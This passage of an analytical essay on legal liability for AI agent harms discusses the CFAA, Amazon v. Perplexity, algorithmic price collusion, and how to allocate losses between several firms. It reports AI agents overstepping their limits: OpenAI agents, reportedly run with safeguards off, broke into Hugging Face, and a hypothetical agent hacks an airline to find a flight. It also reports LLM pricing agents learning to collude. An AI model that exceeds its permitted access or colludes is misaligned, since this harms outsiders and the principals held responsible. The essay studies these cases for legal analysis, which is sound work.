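The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) avoids the problem of economic loss, because it lets victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out what a victim has to prove in a typical civil case:

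1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant lacked authorisation or exceeded it.
3. The defendant obtained information by doing so.
4. The computer was a protected one, which includes almost any computer connected to the internet.
5. The victim lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Hugging Face could probably prove everything except the first element. California's equivalent, section 502 of the Penal Code, requires knowing access, which raises much the same problem.

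Cohen and colleagues think a case against a developer is plausible. They point out that one part of the CFAA punishes people who recklessly cause damage, and that a developer who switches off safeguards on a skilled hacking model may be reckless. But under this part, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), about an early computer worm that spread much faster than its author, Robert Morris, had expected. The court upheld his conviction because he had intended the access, even though he had not intended the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. Both precedents are weaker than they look because Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update, whereas OpenAI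 told its agents to keep to the specified flaw.

Wilful blindness is a more promising route. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person who believes something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. A company that suspected its agents of hacking outsiders and switched off the logs to avoid finding out would risk being treated as knowing about the hacking. OpenAI's missing monitors look similar, but nothing it has published suggests staff left them off to avoid learning what the agents were doing.

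There are good reasons not to stretch the CFAA further. It is a criminal statute, so a broad reading of "intentionally" could send people to prison for accidents. Speakers on the panel that Keith covered warned against assuming a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. The act also expressly bars civil claims for negligently designing software, which suggests Congress did not want it to replace negligence law. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* likewise finds negligence a better fit for the break-in, because OpenAI deliberately ran the models without their usual safeguards but nobody there meant to hack Hugging Face.

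Alston & Bird's lawyers distinguish cases by what the user asked for. If someone tells an agent to hack a company, the agent is simply the tool used to commit the crime. If someone gives a vague order to an agent known for hacking, a court may ask whether the intrusion was so predictable that giving the order amounted to knowing participation. If the agent does something nobody could have anticipated, intent will be very hard to prove, unless the company had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls. OpenAI's case falls between the last two, since its order was specific and forbade other routes, but it had received warnings.

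### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The leading appeal decision on AI agents and the CFAA concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon objected that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI and broke the site's terms. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts.

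On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for that computer to carry out. On the evidence before it, the court concluded that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon. The court wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person". According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

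The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA and its California counterpart. It left open claims in contract and tort. Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer contacts the website directly. The court also did not address how to establish intent when an agent breaks in by itself, because Perplexity's customers plainly meant to visit Amazon.

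In September the court refused Amazon's further request to block the assistant (MediaPost (2026), *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers (Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

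Although the ruling favoured an AI company, its reasoning could hurt OpenAI. If an agent is a tool, somebody must be using it, and only OpenAI was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. That would help a claimant prove that the access was OpenAI's, but not that it was intentional.

The reasoning could also leave some victims with nobody to sue under the CFAA. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a cheap flight and it breaks into an airline's server to find one. The customer used the agent but did not intend a break-in. The developer did not intend one either, and may not have accessed the server at all. The airline would have to rely on a negligence claim, which may not cover its losses.

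### Which shortfalls are real

Foreseeability is the most overstated obstacle to proving liability. The requirement that harm be foreseeable protects developers from liability for dangers nobody had discovered, but not for new versions of familiar ones, and the public record of agents escaping their limits is growing quickly. Opacity is also overstated as an obstacle, at least for injuries to people, because a victim can usually point to a missing limit or safeguard without explaining how the model reached its decision.

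Evidence is scarce, but more so for some claimants than for others. A state attorney general can demand OpenAI's logs and pay people to read them, while someone whose agent lost them $3,000 cannot afford an expert. Disclosure rules and required record-keeping would help both without making careful companies pay damages. They would help less when a company failed to use a monitor that stops only 40% of attacks, because even with perfect evidence, each victim could show less than an even chance that the monitor would have prevented their loss.

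The clearest gap in the law arises when an AI agent breaks into a business's computers. The business can sue for negligence without proving intent, but it may not recover its losses that way. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers those losses only if the business can prove intent. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by letting victims of an intrusion recover their repair costs from whoever carelessly caused it. That would be safer than weakening the meaning of intent in the CFAA, which is also a criminal law.

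Some victims will still lose because the developer took every reasonable precaution, and better evidence cannot help them. Only strict liability would.

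## Who answers when harm arises between several systems or firms?

A victim who can prove carelessness may still face several firms that blame one another. Each may be partly right, because its system might have been harmless alone. Helen Nissenbaum described an earlier form of this problem, in ordinary software, in 1996.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had errors, but its manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards used in earlier models and was slow to believe hospitals' reports. In her account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. She describes the problem of many hands as the difficulty that none of the programmers, engineers, managers and operators may clearly meet both conditions.

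She named three other barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable and therefore nobody's fault, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while using licence terms to deny responsibility for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

An AI agent can involve even more parties. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that combine one company's model with other companies' coordinating software, plug-ins, search tools and sub-agents. The person supervising the agent may see only the final output, even when the mistake happened in a tool whose logs belong to another firm. Dickinson Wright also includes the employee who starts the agent, sometimes without the company's lawyers or IT staff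 knowing it exists.

Investigators may find one faulty part in such a chain. Their job is harder when every part works as intended and the harm comes from how unrelated firms' systems respond to one another. Researchers have measured this best in pricing algorithms.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two firms selling similar products. Each firm's algorithm chose one of 15 prices in each period. Competition would have put the price about 47% above cost, and a monopoly would have roughly doubled that margin. The algorithms could not communicate, started with no knowledge of the market, and were not told to cooperate.

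Each algorithm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It kept a table with a score for every price it could charge after every pair of prices from the previous period, or 3,375 scores in all. After each period it updated one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best score available next period)

α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Because the formula includes next period's best score, an algorithm can learn to give up some profit now for more later. At first the algorithms chose prices at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest score.

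Calvano and colleagues measured the result with an index they call the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 under full collusion, a profit of $185 is a gain of 85% of the extra profit available from collusion. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% as the researchers varied how the algorithms learned and experimented. In their main setting, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

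To check whether the high prices came from collusion or just poor learning, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and both then climbed back to the old price, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. Algorithms with no memory, which could not punish a price cut, earned only modest gains. These tests are good evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

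The algorithms learned very slowly, however. In a typical setting they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let an algorithm experiment with real customers for even a fraction of that time.

### Petrol stations and language models

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody had published a list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They also used decisions at the brands' headquarters to separate the software's effect from a station's own reasons for adopting it.

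Stations without local competitors did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. A 2020 working paper by Assad estimated the increase at 28% where two competing stations had both adopted it. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests weaker competition, but prices alone cannot establish that the algorithms were punishing price cuts as they did in the simulation.

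Language models can arrive at high prices without the long wait. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in much the same simulated market. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but not that its competitor was a computer. The agents could leave notes for themselves but not for each other. The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, as did agents using the newer GPT-5.2.

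Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. Some agents were told not to undermine profitability, and others were told that a lower price usually sells more. Both groups set high prices, but the first earned profits close to those of a monopoly and wrote more often about avoiding price wars. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, it then set higher prices, so this concern was at least part of the cause. A manager could easily have written either instruction without thinking about collusion.

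Agents may also collude without fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to supply, and they divided the market between them.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Customers pay more in all these cases, yet it is hard to say what any firm did wrong. American and European law forbid competitors from agreeing on prices, but generally allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond to them, as a petrol station does when it reads the sign across the road. Calvano and colleagues point out that learned collusion would therefore escape a policy aimed at explicit agreements.

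Courts can act more easily when competitors use the same supplier. Lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spokes, with the supplier as the hub and the firms that adopt its software as the spokes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter article on the petrol study, raises the possibility of collusion among the spokes. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, over its use of competing landlords' confidential data. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to restrict that use. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over pricing software that several Las Vegas hotels had licensed, because the licences themselves did not restrain trade.

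Legislators have also focused on shared software. Since January 2026, California has banned firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and from coercing others into following its recommendations. The state has made conspiracy cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. In New York, a landlord can break a 2025 law by recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that pools several landlords' data.

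None of this clearly covers two firms whose separate agents learn to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning is sensible for firms that don't understand their own software, but prosecutors still have to show that the firms had an agreement.

Dividing the damages would be easier than establishing a legal wrong. Under American antitrust law, each member of a price-fixing conspiracy is liable for three times the harm that the whole group caused, but this rule cannot apply when harm arises between systems without a conspiracy.

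### The accountability theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga think the difficulty goes deeper than any particular law. They prove that shares of responsibility cannot always add up to the required total of 1 in groups where people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, as when a doctor reviews a system's advice and the system then adjusts to the review. If *A* is the autonomy of the loop's least autonomous agent, no member can predict the loop's outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*, because part of what the agents do depends on information that the others lack. No member's share may exceed what they could foresee, so *n* members can together bear at most *n*(1 − *A*), which is less than 1 once *A* passes a threshold.

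Their examples use invented scores. In the hospital example, one doctor and two AI systems form a loop. The lower autonomy score is 0.175, so the shares of responsibility could add up to as much as 3 × 0.825, or about 2.5, when only 1 is needed. In the trading firm example, the score is 0.621 and the limit is about 1.14, which is still enough. To produce a gap, they have to raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.7, which lowers the limit to 0.9 and leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody.

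The cap on each share is the weakest assumption. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody, and somebody dies. Under the cap, he could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility, and the other 99.9% would belong to nobody, even though no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result for less autonomous groups only by assuming that the members' predictions add up to at least 1, which is false for most accidents. Their responsibility gap therefore comes largely from treating the probability of a harm as a limit on blame for it.

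The theorem also fits the problem of many hands poorly. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two but 0.9 for a loop of ten, so adding members makes it easier to assign all the responsibility. And because AI agents can hold shares of responsibility, a division could satisfy every condition while assigning two-thirds of the responsibility for a patient's death to the hospital's software, from which the patient's family could not collect anything.

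Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude from a theorem that organisations with highly autonomous agents must make the agents less autonomous, leave some responsibility unassigned, or hold people responsible for more than they caused or could foresee. The law has long done the last, for example through vicarious liability, so courts do not need to avoid all three, which the theorem proves impossible. The theorem would matter more to someone who wanted to divide moral blame exactly, but few people think that was possible even before AI.

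### Four ways to allocate one loss

Suppose a supermarket delivers groceries with its own robots and, on busy evenings, also hires a small courier firm that uses different robots. One of the supermarket's robots meets one of the courier firm's outside a station. Each tries to give way by predicting the other's next move, but they swerve to the same side several times, and one hits a pedestrian. Her losses come to $100,000.

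Each robot had passed its tests alone, but neither firm had tested them together. The courier had also ignored reports of near misses, so a jury assigns it 70% of the fault and the supermarket 30%. The courier could have prevented the accident with a $2,000 software change, while the supermarket would have had to spend $30,000. The courier has only $10,000 left.

| Rule | Who owes her money | What she receives | What she receives if neither firm was careless |
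|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Each firm owes the full $100,000, but she can collect it only once | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Shares by fault | The supermarket owes $30,000 and the courier $70,000 | $40,000 | Nothing |
| Liability of the cheapest avoider | The courier owes $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Enterprise liability | The supermarket owes $100,000, because both robots were working for its business | $100,000 | $100,000 |

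Under joint and several liability, the supermarket would pay her and then try to recover the courier's 70%, but it would get only $10,000 and bear the other $90,000 itself. That seems harsh for a firm with less than a third of the fault, but the supermarket chose the courier and could have required it to carry insurance, whereas the pedestrian chose neither firm. This argument is weaker when two firms' agents meet by chance online, since neither firm chose the other, but even then the victim is usually the less careless party.

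Dividing the loss by fault is fairer to the firms, but the injured person goes without the share of any firm that cannot pay. Florida generally follows this rule, which is why Tesla owed only its 33% share in *Benavides*. The risk that a firm cannot pay grows with the number of small firms in the chain.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that losses should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. This would give the courier a strong reason to spend the $2,000, if it had enough money to pay a judgment. But a court would have to compare what it would have cost each firm to prevent the harm, when nobody had taken those precautions or seen the behaviour before. The idea is more useful for deciding how firms should share the cost after one of them has paid the victim.

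Enterprise liability is the simplest rule for the pedestrian, who would not have to reconstruct what the robots did. It also gives the supermarket a reason to test the two kinds of robot together, which is the precaution that would have revealed the danger. However, it requires a common enterprise. If the robots had belonged to rival shops, no single firm would have been running the whole operation, and the same is true of competing pricing agents. (OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face raised no such difficulty, since one company owned them all.)

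For injuries to strangers, joint and several liability seems the best general rule, with enterprise liability where one firm organises the work. Neither rule requires the victim to work out how much each system contributed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already imposes joint and several liability when two or more firms are liable for the same damage.

Sometimes nobody can even tell from the evidence which system caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. A court could treat two careless firms the same way if they held the logs that would show whose system caused the harm.

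### Contracts that move the loss

Firms can agree among themselves who will ultimately pay. Suppose the supermarket licenses its robots' navigation software from a developer for $12,000 a year. The contract might disclaim any promise that the software is safe, limit the developer's liability to one year's fees, and require the supermarket to cover any claim that an outsider brings against the developer.

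This contract does not stop the pedestrian from suing the developer, because she never signed it. But if the developer paid her $100,000, it could demand the money back from the supermarket. If the software instead ruined $100,000 of the supermarket's own stock, the supermarket could recover at most $12,000. Either way, the developer loses much of its financial reason to fix the software, although it may be the only firm that can.

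This is Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability, applied to agents. Dickinson Wright describe business customers as stuck between legislators who want to make them liable for their agents and providers whose terms also make them liable. A large customer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a café that wants a capable agent has few providers to choose from and cannot inspect their models.

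The law sets some limits on what companies can disclaim by contract. The European directive does not let a manufacturer exclude or restrict its liability to an injured person, and many American courts refuse to enforce terms that excuse gross negligence. Business customers get less protection, because courts usually assume that companies can look after themselves. That assumption is reasonable for known risks, but it is hard to bargain over behaviour that neither side has imagined.

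Contracts can also make responsibility easier to trace. Once the high-risk rules of the EU AI Act apply, the provider of a high-risk system will need written agreements with most of its suppliers about the information and technical access they must give it. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out who controls each part of an agent, what evidence each firm should keep, and when a duty to monitor or compensate passes from one firm to another. Firms could already settle many of these questions in their contracts.

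### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can copy, alter and run them. The licence usually disclaims liability, and the developer has no continuing relationship with most users. The developer cannot monitor what users do, correct every copy or switch any copy off.

Harvard Magazine describes responsibility for open models as diffuse because no single organisation maintains or deploys every version. A later user may also have created the danger. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o malicious by fine-tuning it, and someone could do the same to a harmless open model without telling its developer. It would be unfair to make the developer answer for every alteration.

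The firm that puts the model into a product is usually a better target. Under the European directive, a company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, even when the volunteers who wrote it are exempt. The AI Act similarly treats a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. If the courier had built its robots around a free model, it would be responsible for them as their manufacturer.

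This works when the company is solvent and easy to find, but somebody running an altered model on a rented server may be neither. The original developer may then be the only party worth suing. Because it cannot recall the model, it should have to test more carefully before release than a company that can withdraw its model the next day. A negligence rule can require this extra care without making the developer pay for everything strangers later do with the model. But if the developer was careful and nobody can find the user, the victim will have no one to sue.
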